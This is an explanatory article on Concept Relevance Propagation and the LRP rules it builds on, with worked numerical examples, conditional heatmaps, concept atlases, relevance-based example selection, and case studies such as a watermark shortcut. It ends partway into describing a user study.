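# Concept Relevance Propagation and the epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules

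## What does a gradient map show, and how does relevance propagation differ?

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) explains a single prediction of a neural network. For a photograph that an image classifier labels "dog", CRP identifies the internal channels the prediction relied on, calculates how much each contributed, and shows which parts of the photograph each contribution came from. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) introduced CRP in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* as an extension of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced LRP in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

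LRP starts from a network's output score and works backwards, dividing the score at each layer among the neurons in the layer below. The epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules are three ways to divide it. CRP uses the same rules as settings, and the choice among them affects how noisy, stable and accurate an explanation is.

Gradient maps and relevance propagation both produce attributions, which score each element of the input, such as a pixel, by how much it mattered to one output of the model. Colouring the pixels by their scores gives an attribution map, or heatmap. The simplest such map for a deep network is the gradient map, which scores each pixel by the derivative of the output with respect to that pixel. The case for LRP began with criticism of gradient maps.

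### Layers, channels and scores

A neural network is a stack of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum, z. In image networks this function is usually the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which becomes an input to the layer above. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed, so only the activations differ from one image to the next.

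Most networks in the CRP literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and repeats the same computation at every position. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, which maps where one pattern occurs. For example, one channel may be active on red patches and another on fur. At the top of the network is one neuron per class, whose value is the class score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, but explanations normally start from the score, since a class's probability can rise merely because other classes' scores fall, even if its own score stays the same.

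### The gradient as an explanation

A gradient map, also called gradient saliency, shows the derivative of a class score with respect to each pixel, usually as an absolute value. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) brought gradient maps to deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, in which the class score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a bias, and took the size of a pixel's weight as its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function near any one image, with the derivatives serving as the weights. One backward pass computes all of them. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's red, green and blue channels.

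A high value in a gradient map marks a pixel where a small change moves the score a lot. Such pixels tend to lie on the object, so the map carries information about the object's location. Simonyan and colleagues used their maps to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which allowed five guesses per image. Their error was 46.4%, using a network trained without object positions. The winner, which was trained with them, had an error of 29.9%.

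The step from weight to importance is less secure, even for a linear model. Take one with three inputs,

f(x) = 4·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 1·x₃,

and the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 6, x₃ = 1. The score is 0 + 3 − 1 = 2. The gradient is (4, 0.5, −1), so a gradient map ranks x₁ far above the rest. But x₁ is zero and added nothing to this score. The input with the smallest weight, x₂, supplied 3, and x₃ took 1 away. Weight times value is the natural measure of what an input contributed here, and *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning* presents LRP as the extension of that measure from linear models to deep ones.

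The weight of 4 shows how the score would change, since raising x₁ by one unit would add 4. The numbers 0, 3 and −1 show what made up the score. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, drew the same contrast for a car detector. A gradient shows what would make the image more or less of a car, while the more basic question is what makes it a car. They also showed that the squared derivatives, summed over all pixels, equal the squared length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the score changes around the image, and not the score itself. In the linear model above, every input has the same gradient map, whatever its score.

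In photographs too, gradients can be high on pixels that are not evidence for the predicted class. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) discusses a picture of a rooster partly covered by yellow flowers. The flowers get high gradients because changing those pixels to restore the bird behind them would raise the rooster score, but the evidence for a rooster is its red comb and wattle. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reports large gradients on stretches of empty street in a picture of a scooter.

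Gradients can also miss features that mattered. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point to saturation, where the score is locally flat, so a feature can have changed the prediction substantially and still have a derivative near zero. For example, f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although setting x to 0 would lower the score to 0.

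### Gradient times input

The cheapest repair is to multiply each derivative by the value of its input:

x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

This quantity is called gradient times input. In the linear example it equals (0, 3, −1), which are the contributions. Montavon and colleagues describe the product as a joint condition: an input element counts if it is present in the data and the model reacts to it. Papers use the word "saliency" differently. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper on language models, "saliency" means gradient times input and the plain gradient measures "sensitivity", whereas work on images has mostly followed Simonyan and colleagues in calling the plain gradient a saliency map. Here, gradient saliency means the plain gradient.

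For a deep network, whether the products add up to the score depends on the biases. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling the input doubles every activation and hence the score, and in general f(t·x) = t·f(x) for any positive t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t, at t = 1, gives

Σ_i x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = f(x).

The products therefore sum exactly to the score. The derivation covers bias-free ReLU networks, which are only piecewise linear, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they write that the equality holds only if f is linear. The equality generally fails when the network has biases.

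Multiplying the gradient by the input also introduces a reference point. According to *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), it amounts to a comparison with an input of all zeros. The score therefore mixes a pixel's importance to the model with its difference from zero. If zero stands for black, a black pixel always scores zero, however much the prediction depends on its being black.

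### Relevance propagation, step by step

LRP gets at contributions by another route. Its definition contains no derivatives. It retraces the sums that the network computed on the way up. Write x_i for the activation of neuron i and w_ij for the weight that connects it to neuron j in the layer above. The contribution of i to j is

z_ij = x_i · w_ij,

and the whole sum at neuron j is z_j = Σ_i z_ij + b_j, where b_j is the bias. The basic procedure of Bach and colleagues then runs as follows.

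1. Pick one output, for instance the score for "dog", and set its relevance equal to that score, f(x). The other outputs get no relevance.
2. From each neuron j with relevance R_j, send every neuron i below it a message in proportion to its contribution: R_(i←j) = (z_ij / z_j) · R_j.
3. At each lower neuron, add up the messages that arrive from above: R_i = Σ_j R_(i←j).
4. Treat the result as the new starting layer and repeat, down to the pixels.

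A neuron has high relevance if it was active and strongly connected to relevant neurons in the layer above. A ReLU neuron with zero activation contributes nothing to the layer above, so it receives no relevance and passes none on. Relevance can be negative, which marks evidence against the class.

Without biases the total stays the same from layer to layer, because the shares that each neuron hands down sum to one:

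Σ_i R_i = Σ_j R_j · (Σ_i z_ij) / z_j = Σ_j R_j.

This property is called conservation, and when it holds at every layer, the relevances of the pixels sum to f(x). Montavon and colleagues compare it with an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into a node equals the current flowing out. A bias breaks conservation because the shares at neuron j then sum to 1 − b_j/z_j instead of 1. The bias absorbs a fraction b_j/z_j of the relevance, or adds relevance when b_j and z_j have opposite signs. When exact conservation matters, Bach and colleagues allow for spreading the missing amount over the lower neurons.

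### A network worked by hand

In a small example network, three inputs with values 2, 1 and 0 feed two ReLU neurons, A and B. There are no biases, and the output score is A − B. The weights into A are 1, 2 and 6, and those into B are 2, −2 and 1. So A = 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 and B = 4 − 2 + 0 = 2, which gives a score of 2.

Relevance propagation starts at the output, which has relevance 2. The contributions to the output are +4 from A and −2 from B, which sum to 2, so A receives (4/2)·2 = 4 and B receives (−2/2)·2 = −2. This means that neuron A counted in favour of the class and B against it. A then passes down its 4 in the proportions 2/4, 2/4 and 0, and B passes down its −2 in the proportions 4/2, −2/2 and 0.

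| Input | Value | Message from A | Message from B | Relevance | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | −4 | −2 | −1 |
| x₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The relevances sum to 2, the score. The gradient is largest for x₃, which contributed nothing. The message from B to x₂ is positive, although the weight between them is negative, because B lowers the class score and x₂ raises it by reducing B's activation. Bach and colleagues describe this change of sign as a property of the rule, under which a neuron that contributes against the overall sum receives relevance of the opposite sign.

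Adding a bias of 1 to A raises its value to 5 and the score to 3. A still passes down 2, 2 and 0, and the remaining 1 goes to the bias, so the input relevances sum to 2 while the score is 3. Propagating relevance does not by itself solve saturation. In the saturated function from earlier, the only hidden neuron is off at x = 2 and the entire score of 1 comes from the output bias, so basic LRP assigns the input a relevance of zero, just as the gradient does.

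In the table, multiplying the values by the gradients gives −2, 4 and 0, which are exactly the relevances. The basic rule and gradient times input always agree on bias-free ReLU networks, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) recasts the closely related epsilon rule as a gradient computation. At the level of pixels, basic LRP therefore adds little to gradient times input. The value of propagating relevance backward has to come from the freedom to change the rule and from the relevances computed for the neurons between input and output.

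### Why a rule needs more than conservation

Conservation alone is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that splits the score among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of their contributions. On the linear model above, that rule would turn (0, 3, −1) into (0, 1.5, 0.5). The total is still 2, but x₃, which lowered the score, now appears to have raised it. They therefore defined LRP by a set of constraints, which many rules can meet.

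The basic rule can also produce very large relevances of opposite sign when a neuron's positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If the contributions are 10 and −9.9, their sum is 0.1, so the two inputs in the layer below receive 100 and −99 times the neuron's relevance. The epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules all divide relevance differently, which can limit this effect.

Early comparisons favoured LRP over plain gradients. Samek and colleagues took 5,040 ImageNet photographs and replaced patches of nine by nine pixels with random values, starting with the patches that a map ranked highest. The class score fell faster with LRP's ranking than with the gradient's. On 4,154 newsgroup posts, deleting the top-ranked words also reduced accuracy more when LRP ranked them. LRP can also mark evidence against a class with negative relevance, whereas the absolute gradient is never negative. For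 a post that the model had correctly classified as medicine, LRP gave negative relevance to words such as "astronaut" and "Shuttle", which point towards space flight.

These results should be read with some caution, partly because Samek and Müller were among the inventors of LRP. More importantly, the experiments compared LRP with the absolute gradient, not with gradient times input, so they are clearer evidence for measuring contribution instead of sensitivity than for using propagation instead of derivatives.

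Checking whether methods agree does not settle the matter either. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. In their view, every attribution depends on assumptions, such as the zero reference in gradient times input or the rule for dividing relevance in LRP. Choosing a rule therefore requires an outside standard, and three recur in the literature. Faithfulness is how well the scores match what the model depends on. Researchers usually test it by removing the high-scoring parts of the input, as Samek and colleagues did. Robustness is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Noise is variation in a map, often between neighbouring pixels, that does not correspond to evidence the model uses.

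### Where, but not what

A map could meet all three standards and still leave its reader unsure how to interpret it. Achtibat and colleagues show one for a Northern Flicker, a North American woodpecker. The highest relevance lies on the head, around a black eye and a red stripe. The map doesn't show whether the colour or the shape of these parts mattered, or how much they mattered compared with the speckled plumage. The researchers report that maps for other birds nearly always highlight the head or upper body too.

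In a starker example, a network estimates the ages of three people from their faces, and all three maps highlight the eyes. Achtibat and colleagues found that the network used different evidence for each person: large irises and round eyes for a child in the 3 to 7 age group, more visible white of the eye and more apparent eyebrows for an adult between 25 and 32, and heavy wrinkles and pronounced tear sacs for someone over 60.

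The ambiguity arises because each pixel gets a single number that combines everything the network computed from that pixel. Gradient saliency, gradient times input and LRP all share this ambiguity, and a better rule for dividing relevance would not remove it. However, LRP computes the missing detail while propagating relevance back to the input. In the worked example, the final map (−2, 4, 0) is the sum of two columns, (2, 2, 0) through A and (−4, 2, 0) through B. CRP obtains its conditional maps by keeping such columns separate, using channels instead of single neurons.

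## How does Concept Relevance Propagation split one explanation into several?

LRP already gives a separate explanation for each class, because it sets the relevance of every output except the chosen one to zero before the backward pass. Otherwise, the map would be the sum of all the class maps, and a positive pixel would not be evidence for any particular class. CRP also sets the relevance of all but a few channels to zero at a hidden layer, then passes the remaining relevance down to the pixels. The resulting conditional map shows only the evidence that reached the class score through the selected channels.

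### Masking the backward pass

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and one channel in a hidden layer l responds to fur. CRP starts as LRP does and propagates the "dog" score down to layer l, which gives every neuron there a relevance. CRP then multiplies these values by a mask, which is 1 for the neurons of the fur channel and 0 for all others, and propagates the result to the input by the usual rule.

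Achtibat and colleagues write the masked step as an extension of the basic LRP formula:

R_(i←j)(x | θ ∪ θ_l) = (z_ij / z_j) · Σ_(c∈θ_l) δ_jc · R_j(x | θ).

Here x is the input, θ is the set of conditions that apply above layer l, and θ_l is the set of channels selected in layer l. The Kronecker delta δ_jc equals 1 if neuron j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise, so the sum is 1 for neurons in selected channels and 0 for the rest. Only neurons in selected channels pass relevance down, and they divide it among the neurons below exactly as in LRP. In a layer without conditions, the sum is set to 1 for every neuron, which gives ordinary LRP.

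In a convolutional layer, the mask keeps or drops a channel at all positions, so the map can still show where in the input the channel's relevance comes from. A fully connected layer, where every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer below, has no positions, so the mask keeps or drops each neuron separately.

In the worked example with neurons A and B, the conditional map for each neuron is the column of messages from that neuron.

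A user can choose the channels by hand, but Achtibat and colleagues mostly choose them automatically. They run an ordinary LRP pass, rank the channels of one layer by relevance and compute a conditional map for each of the highest-ranked. They pick the layers arbitrarily from the lower, middle and upper parts of the network. The layer affects what the explanation can contain, since channels in low layers tend to respond to edges and textures and those in high layers to objects and their parts.

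The backward pass can also start from a channel's own activations instead of a class score. The resulting map shows where in the image the channel responded to its pattern, whether or not that response affected the class score. Starting from the class score shows where the channel contributed to that score. The two maps can differ greatly. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that respond to buttons and keys. The channels' activations partly overlapped on a photograph of a remote control, but in the conditional maps for "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, the channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance, and the fourth had none. For "laptop computer", the signs were almost reversed.

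### Conditions within and across layers

A condition can include several channels. Channels in the same layer combine like a logical OR, because relevance continues if it passes through any of them. Channels in different layers combine like AND, because relevance has to pass through every mask on the way down. For example, "dog and fur" is an AND condition because "dog" selects a neuron in the output layer and "fur" selects a channel in a lower layer.

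The relevance of a pixel is a sum over all paths from the class score down to that pixel, where each path contributes the score multiplied by the shares along the way. A mask deletes the paths that run through unselected channels. In a plain stack of layers, each path passes through one neuron per layer, so selecting two channels in the same layer keeps the paths through either one. Selecting channels in two different layers keeps only the paths that pass through selected channels in both layers.

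For example, suppose the fur channel has 5 units of relevance, an eye channel in the same layer has 3, and the layer's other channels have none. A stripe channel one layer down receives 2 units from fur and 1 from eye. Selecting fur or eye keeps 8 units, selecting stripes alone keeps 3, and selecting fur and stripes keeps 2. The AND keeps only relevance that passes through both channels, so a pixel can appear in both the fur map and the stripe map but be blank in the "fur and stripes" map if its relevance arrived by separate paths.

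### Why the maps add up

The forward pass fixes the contributions z_ij and the sums z_j, so the share z_ij/z_j does not depend on how much relevance neuron j has. Each backward step multiplies relevances by constants and adds the results, which makes the backward pass linear in relevance.

Let R be the list of all relevances in layer l, and let R_c be the same list with every channel except c set to zero. The lists R_c add up to R. If M stands for the whole backward pass from layer l to the pixels, linearity gives

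M(R) = M(Σ_c R_c) = Σ_c M(R_c).

The left side is the ordinary LRP map, and the right side is the sum of the conditional maps of all channels in the layer. The same argument applies to the epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules, whose shares also depend only on activations and weights. It does not require conservation, so it also holds for networks with biases.

The channel maps add up to the ordinary map only if every channel is included, and a typical display shows about five. In one example from Achtibat and colleagues, a network recognises a hedge maze. Four of the five most relevant channels respond to lines and stripes, which match the paths, and one responds to grass. The ordinary map also marks the lower corners of the picture and trees in the background. These five channels do not explain those areas, so other channels must account for them.

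Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so relevance can bypass a layer. In a ResNet34, a common network of this type, Achtibat and colleagues found that one layer received about 52% of the relevance on average and another only 0.6%. A layer's channels can account only for the relevance that passes through that layer.

### How much each channel contributed

Adding up a conditional map gives the total relevance of the selected channels:

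R(x | θ) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ).

Relevance can be summed over the pixels or over any layer where all the masks have already taken effect. If relevance is conserved exactly, the total is the same in all of these places. In a network with biases, totals are comparable only if they come from the same layer.

Totals are useful because a heatmap's colours show relevance per pixel, which can rank the channels differently. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

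| Channel | Total relevance | Pixels covered | Relevance per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 5 | 100 | 0.05 |
| Eye | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

Fur contributed more to the prediction, but each eye pixel has ten times the relevance of a fur pixel. Achtibat and colleagues scale their heatmaps by the largest absolute value, so the eye would appear in full colour and the fur at a tenth of that intensity. A reader of the ordinary map would probably conclude that the dog's eye determined the prediction. Scaling each conditional map separately would hide the tenfold difference, because both would reach full colour.

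The same thing happened with a real photograph of a dog and VGG-16, a widely used convolutional network. The fur channel had a higher total relevance than the eye channel, although the eye stood out in the ordinary map. The eye stood out partly because the map of a third channel, for snouts, also had relevance there.

The totals also show that the dotted texture of the Northern Flicker's plumage was the most relevant feature for this prediction, which the ordinary map did not show. Conditional maps placed a "red spot" channel and a "black eyes" channel on the head, two "dots" channels on the torso, and a channel for elongated dots and stripes on the wings. The researchers chose these names based on their own interpretation of example images.

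### Regions and the concept atlas

The sum can also run over part of an image. For a region I,

R_I(x | θ) = Σ_(i∈I) R_i(x | θ),

which measures how much relevance the selected channels placed inside that region. Computing this for every channel in a layer and sorting the results shows what the network used there. In a photograph of a white stork, the three most relevant channels on the beak all respond to red or orange. On the wing, the top three respond to textures, such as parallel lines.

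Ranking channels by their relevance within one region helps explain why an ordinary map marks something unexpected. In a picture that the network labelled "tabby cat", the map put a little relevance on flowers at the bottom edge. None of the most relevant channels for the whole image seemed to relate to flowers. Ranking the channels for that region alone showed that vegetation had slightly raised the cat score. A channel that responds to flowerpots had 6.1% of the region's relevance, and one that responds to pasture had 5.4%.

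A concept atlas repeats this ranking across the whole image. A segmentation algorithm first divides the image into super-pixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Each patch takes the colour of its most relevant channel, and a pattern of dots shows the second most relevant. In the atlas for the Northern Flicker, the "red spot" and "black eyes" channels rank highest on the head, and the two "dots" channels fill most of the upper body. The "red spot" channel ranks second on the tail, where the network detected a red stripe in the feathers.

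An atlas that uses single pixels instead of patches shows smaller details but can look noisy when many channels are involved or their maps are grainy. Achtibat and colleagues also blank out areas whose average relevance per pixel is less than a tenth of the maximum. They use the average rather than the sum for a single pixel so that widely spread concepts are less likely to disappear.

The atlas shows how the channels rank but not how much their relevance differs. For the flowers in the cat picture, the flowerpot channel would get the main colour with only 6.1% of the relevance. It is therefore best to read an atlas together with the regional totals.

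### Breaking a channel into lower channels

A channel's activations depend on the channels in the layer below, and relevance messages show which of those mattered for a particular image. Take a channel j in layer l and a channel i in the layer below. Adding up all the messages between them gives

R_(i←j)(x | θ) = Σ_(u,v) Σ_(p,q) R_((u,v,i)←(p,q,j))(x | θ),

where (p,q) runs over the positions in channel j and (u,v) over those in channel i. Sorting the lower channels by this number gives the composition of channel j for this image and this class. Earlier methods drew similar graphs from weights or typical activations, which describe a whole model or class instead of a single prediction.

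Achtibat and colleagues illustrate such a graph with a photograph of a bee eater, a brightly coloured bird, and a VGG-16 trained on the large ImageNet collection of labelled photographs. They start from a channel they call "animal on branch". In the two convolutional layers below it, the graph leads to channels for the branch, such as "wood (horizontal)" and "brown, knobby", and for the plumage, such as "colorful feathers" and "colorful threads". The width of each connecting line shows how much relevance flowed along it. Feathers or fur together with horizontal structures activated the channel in this image, but other combinations could activate it in other images.

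A graph can also show that a channel's name needs correcting. For an image of a leopard, the researchers examined a channel they call "animal in dry grassland". Its most important lower channels respond to vegetation, but another responds to dots and spots, so the channel uses the leopard's coat as well as its surroundings.

A graph with several levels needs more than one backward pass. A pass conditioned on the top channel gives the correct relevance for each channel one layer down, but two layers down, the relevance that arrived through different intermediate channels has merged. To separate it, CRP runs a new pass for each intermediate channel, with an AND condition on that channel and the top one. In the bee eater graph, where each channel branches into two lower ones, this takes one pass for the first level and two more for the second. The number of passes grows quickly if every branch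 continues.

### Computing cost

A mask only multiplies relevances by 0 or 1, so a conditional pass takes about as much computation as an ordinary one. Fraunhofer HHI, the research institute behind CRP, describes using the method in two stages. The preparatory stage runs once and collects example images for the channels. The second stage explains a given prediction, starting with an ordinary backward pass that yields the relevance of every hidden channel. The conditional passes are needed only to locate the channels in the input.

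Achtibat and colleagues timed both stages on a VGG-16 with 13 convolutional layers. On a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, searching 50,000 ImageNet photographs for examples took 27 minutes, and cropping and masking those examples took another 50 minutes. Explaining one prediction, with conditional maps for its most relevant channels, took less than a second. Computing maps for all 512 channels of one layer took 11.6 seconds, or 8 seconds on a faster card, but this is rarely necessary because an atlas displays only a few channels.

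### What masking adds and what LRP adds

Masking does not depend on LRP. By the chain rule, a gradient is also a sum of terms that each pass through one channel:

∂f/∂x_i = Σ_c Σ_(j∈c) (∂f/∂a_j) · (∂a_j/∂x_i),

where a_j is the activation of neuron j in the chosen layer. Keeping the terms for one channel gives a conditional gradient map, and the maps of all channels add up to the ordinary gradient map. Achtibat and colleagues describe conditions such as "dog and fur" as possible only with CRP, which is too strong as a claim about the arithmetic. They also credit Chris Olah and colleagues with an earlier, informal demonstration that located hidden features with attribution maps, using a linear approximation.

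The difference lies in what the totals mean, as the worked example shows. Its score is 2.

| Method | Map through A | Map through B | Sum of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 2, 6), total 9 | (−2, 2, −1), total −1 | (−1, 4, 5), total 8 |
| LRP, basic rule | (2, 2, 0), total 4 | (−4, 2, 0), total −2 | (−2, 4, 0), total 2 |

Both methods split cleanly into two maps, but only the LRP totals of 4 and −2 divide the score between A and B. The gradient totals of 9 and −1 have no fixed relation to it. Channel totals, regional rankings and composition graphs all rely on dividing the score in this way. Computing the same sums from a gradient would compare sensitivities instead, with the same problems as gradient saliency.

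Masked gradient times input would divide the score just as well here, since it matches the basic rule in a ReLU network without biases. LRP adds a choice of propagation rules, and the masks work with any of them, including composites that use different rules in different layers.

### Masking a channel is not removing it

Conservation makes a channel's relevance correspond to its impact on the prediction, as Achtibat and colleagues argue, but only in a limited sense. The mask acts after the network has computed its output, so the activations, the sums z_j and the class score remain those of the complete network. Removing a channel means setting its activations to zero and running the forward pass again. Neurons in higher layers then receive different sums, some ReLUs switch on or off, and other channels may compensate for the loss.

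A channel's relevance can differ from how much the score falls when that channel is set to zero. For example, a network can use a ReLU neuron to output the larger of two channel activations, P and Q, as Q + max(0, P − Q). With P = 4 and Q = 3, the score is 3 + 1 = 4. Under the basic rule, the ReLU neuron has relevance 1 and passes 4 to P and −3 to Q. Q also receives 3 through its direct connection to the output, so its total relevance is zero and P has all 4. Setting P to zero, however, lowers the score only from 4 to 3, because the network then outputs Q.

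Relevance divides the class score among the network's channels. It can suggest which channels to remove, but testing whether a channel affects the score requires removing it and comparing the new score with the original. Across 250 images, switching off the most relevant channels first lowered the class score quickly, so on average the ranking helps identify the channels that affect it.

In a photograph of a safe with a watermark across it, the ordinary relevance map highlighted the watermark. Achtibat and colleagues found the 20 channels with the most relevance in that region and set them to zero one after another in the forward pass. The watermark channels had helped the prediction, but the network still classified the picture as a safe without them. In a picture of a man in swimming trunks, the most relevant channels responded to skin, hair and water, and none responded specifically to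 the trunks. The network's confidence fell quickly when the researchers switched off the channels for bare skin. Relevance alone would not have shown that only the second prediction depended on the suspicious channels.

The researchers also tried adding a feature. A network trained to classify skin lesions had channels that responded to coloured band-aids, which appear in many of its training images. They copied the hidden activations of a band-aid into 160 images that had none. On average, the score for melanocytic nevi, or common moles, rose more than any other class's score, and the band-aid channels gained relevance. Replacing the band-aid with plain skin in 25 other images had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that band-aids influence the network's output. However, each replacement changed every channel in the band-aid's area, so the experiment does not show how much any single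 channel contributed.

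## How does a user learn what a channel stands for, and does it help?

A conditional map shows where a channel's evidence lies, but not which concept the channel stands for. If the map covers a dog's back, the channel might respond to fur, the colour brown or a curved outline, and the map would look the same in each case. People choose names such as "fur" and "red spot" by looking at other images involving the same channel and deciding what those images have in common.

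The name people give a channel depends on which images they see. The usual method, activation maximization, picks the images in which the channel is most active. It can also generate an artificial image by adjusting pixels until the activation peaks, but people tend to find such images harder to interpret than photographs. Achtibat and colleagues propose Relevance Maximization (RelMax), which uses only real examples from a dataset and picks those in which the channel was most relevant to an output.

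### Ranking images by relevance

A channel has one neuron for each position in the image, so its many values have to become a single number before images can compete. There are two common ways to do this. For activation maximization, with a_i as the activation of neuron i, they are

T_sum(x) = Σ_i a_i(x) and T_max(x) = max_i a_i(x).

RelMax replaces the activations with relevances:

T_sum(x) = Σ_i R_i(x | θ) and T_max(x) = max_i R_i(x | θ).

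The sum favours images in which the concept covers a large area or occurs many times, while the maximum favours images with a single strong spot. For example, if a channel has relevances of 1, 1, 1 and 1 at four positions in one image and 3, 0, 0 and 0 in another, the sum ranks the first image higher (4 against 3) and the maximum ranks the second higher (3 against 1).

RelMax finds the examples by running every image in the dataset through the network, propagating relevance back from a class score to the channel, and sorting the images by the chosen target. A user then sees the top few, often eight. The score is normally the one for the image's true class, but the condition θ can specify any other class.

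Choosing the class can make a channel much easier to name. For one channel of a VGG-16, the top examples over all classes were mixed objects, many of them red. The channel was most relevant on average for the classes strawberry, ambulance and hen. The examples for these classes showed red berries, red stripes and the red skin on a hen's head, which left little doubt that the channel stood for red. Activation maximization can sort its examples by class only if the images have labels, because an activation has no link to any particular output.

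The dataset from which the examples are drawn matters too. In a network trained only on birds, the best examples for a channel often show whole birds of the same species, which share many features. When the researchers added ImageNet photographs to the pool, the examples for one channel shared only small dots, and those for another shared only a red spot.

### Cropping and masking the examples

A whole photograph contains more than the concept, so the first step is to crop it to the receptive field of the most active or most relevant neuron, which is the part of the image that can affect that neuron. Achtibat and colleagues find this area with a special LRP rule that treats every contribution as equal to 1. Relevance then spreads evenly over all connected neurons, whatever their weights, and every pixel it reaches belongs to the receptive field.

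In high layers, the receptive field can cover most of the image, so cropping to it removes little. The researchers therefore compute a conditional map for each example, smooth it, and black out the parts of the image where the map is below a threshold. In several figures, the threshold is 40% of the map's maximum.

The masks corrected some natural misreadings of what a channel responds to. One example showed a field of flowers, but the channel responded to red and orange pots near a bottom corner. Another set included a bird with a bright red spot on its head and a drilling machine that gave off a blue spark. The channel responded to the stripes on the bird's breast and to the fine, hair-like sparks. The researchers admit that the full photographs had misled them too.

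However, masking removes weaker evidence along with the distractions, so a masked example can make a channel look more specific than it is.

### Why strong activation can mislead

A channel can be very active and still contribute nothing, because the layer above may discard its signal. Suppose channels C and D feed a neuron that computes max(0, C − D). In one image C is 10 and D is 12, so the neuron outputs 0 and passes no relevance down. In another image C is 4 and D is 1, so the neuron outputs 3 and C receives 4/3 of the neuron's relevance. Activation maximization would choose the first image to represent C, even though C had no effect through this neuron in that image. RelMax would choose the second, provided the neuron's relevance is positive.

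Activation and relevance are too weakly related to be interchangeable. Achtibat and colleagues found a correlation of 0.111 between the average activation and average relevance of the neurons in one ResNet channel. For a single strongly active neuron, the correlation across images was 0.547.

Ranking classes by relevance instead of activation can change the name a user gives a channel. For example, of the ten classes that activated one VGG-16 channel most on average, eight were types of vehicle, and the other two were bananas and artichokes. A user might conclude that the channel responded to bright cars and coarse patterns. The classes for which it was most relevant were alligator, limousine and crocodile. Reptile scales also have a coarse pattern, but the reptiles and limousines were grey, so bright colour no longer seemed important. In the top alligator image, the channel was the second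 most relevant in its layer, with 5.1% of the total absolute relevance. In the ambulance image that activated it most, it ranked 27th by relevance, with 0.8%.

RelMax also depends less on the choice between sum and maximum. For one channel, both RelMax targets and the activation sum selected images of the sea, but the activation maximum selected mostly dogs' legs with long fur. For another, the activation sum selected round orange objects, while the other three targets selected bow ties and neckties. Across the convolutional layers of a VGG-16, the sum and maximum sets generally overlapped more under RelMax than under activation.

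A method could select the same misleading images every time, so stability doesn't prove that the examples are right. The researchers accept that a clear numerical comparison is difficult because there is no independent record of what a channel means. They recommend looking at both the activation-based examples, which show what can excite a channel, and the relevance-based examples, which show which of those patterns the network uses. RelMax examples also depend on the propagation rule, because a different rule assigns different relevances and may change the ranking.

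### The watermark on the safe

For the watermarked photograph of a safe, examples chosen by activation suggested that the channels with the most relevance on the watermark detected thin white strokes, such as whiskers and the threads of a spider's web. Nothing in these examples pointed to a watermark. The RelMax examples for the same channels mostly showed written characters.

The network still recognised the safe with the top 20 of these channels switched off, but that result comes from a single photograph, and the network may depend more on watermarks in other photographs.

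RelMax can be used to search for those other cases. The researchers took one of the watermark channels and looked for the classes for which it was most relevant. Photographs of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers carried similar watermarks, some too faint to notice easily. Conditional maps confirmed that the channel's relevance came from the characters. The network had learned a shortcut shared by several unrelated classes, which an ordinary map of one photograph of a safe could not have shown.

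The same channel helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads, so deleting it would remove a legitimate feature along with the shortcut. Achtibat and colleagues therefore suggest correcting the channel's effect only for the classes where it detects watermarks.

### Channels that activate alike but disagree

The four button and key channels from the previous section show a different weakness of activation. Achtibat and colleagues found them by measuring how similarly channels respond. To compare two channels, they take one channel's example images, compute the cosine similarity between the two channels' activation maps on each image, and average the results. They repeat this with the other channel's examples and average the two figures. A value of 1 means the maps always have the same pattern, and 0 means they never overlap.

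This measure grouped the four channels together in a cluster whose examples included laptop keys, round buttons, telephone keys and roofing shingles. A user might think the channels are duplicates and merge them to simplify the explanation.

The round-button channels and the keyboard channel had relevances of opposite sign for both the remote control and the laptop. Adding the channels together would hide the distinction the network was using, because these relevances would cancel. The fourth channel mattered little for either class but was highly relevant for typewriter keyboards. RelMax examples make this pattern understandable by showing round buttons for some channels and rectangular keys for another.

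### Testing the explanations on people

In these cases, the method's inventors were the ones using it. To test whether it also helps other people, Achtibat and colleagues ran a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They asked participants to judge from an explanation whether a black border around an image had influenced the network's prediction.

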